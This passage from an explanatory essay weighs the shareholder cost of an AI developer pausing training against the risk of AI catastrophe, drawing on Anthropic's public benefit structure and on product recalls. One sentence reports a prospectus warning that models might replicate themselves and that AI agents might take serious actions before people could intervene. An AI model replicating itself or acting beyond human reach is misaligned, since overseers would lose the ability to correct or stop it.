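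Nolan also reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. The value of a particular halt depends on how much it reduces that risk, so an estimate far above a 3% break-even doesn't by itself show that a halt is worth its cost. If six weeks of extra safety work lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, the benefit to shareholders, counting only their shares, would be $1.2 billion, much less than the $37 billion cost. The share price leaves out the value of their lives, which they would also lose in such a disaster.

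Many shareholders have interests beyond the value of one company. A pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose money across its whole portfolio in a catastrophe, and it may own shares in the rivals that gain when one developer halts alone. On purely financial grounds, its break-even point should be closer to society's than that of an investor who owns only Anthropic shares.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom than most to consider outsiders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.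 Ordinary shareholders would therefore struggle to make Anthropic use their break-even point, but it isn't required to use society's either. EconoTimes notes that the company admits commercial goals and competition affect its safety decisions.

### Where the comparison with recalls fails

Recalls are useful evidence that investors react to the business at stake and that hiding a serious defect can be expensive, but they are a poor guide to how long an AI halt will last. A kettle maker that recalls a faulty heating element knows what to replace, while an AI developer may not know how to correct a model's behaviour or how to tell when it has succeeded. Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January, and OpenAI promised to resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards. A training pause is therefore more like a suspended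 drug trial, where much of the loss comes from the chance that the work never resumes. If there is a 5% chance that a developer has to abandon a line of models worth 30% of the company, that chance alone costs 1.5% of the company's value.

A kettle maker can also wait for the first reports of fire and still recall the remaining kettles. That option is valuable, which is one reason some companies delay. An AI developer may not have it. According to EconoTimes's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, the company warns that models might replicate and that AI agents might take serious actions before anyone could intervene. If the first sign of a fault is a catastrophe, a developer can't use early incidents to refine its estimate of *p* and has to decide while the evidence is still weak.

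Past recalls provide almost no evidence about losses on that scale. Even Volkswagen, after its 33% fall, survived and went on paying its bills for a decade. Data from another thousand recalls could make the estimate of the average loss much more precise, but it wouldn't show what a catastrophic AI failure would cost, because no recall in the sample resembles one.

Estimates based on recalls may also understate what a halt costs a developer. A carmaker that repairs last year's model can keep designing next year's, whereas a developer that pauses training stops work on the products that justify most of its share price. The pause may also delay later models, because developers use their newest model to help build the next one.

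There have also been too few AI pauses for investors to know what to expect. Car recalls are so common that investors have probably priced in much of their cost. The first few AI pauses may alarm or impress investors because they are new. If developers start pausing regularly, each announcement should move share prices less, even if the pauses cost as much as before.
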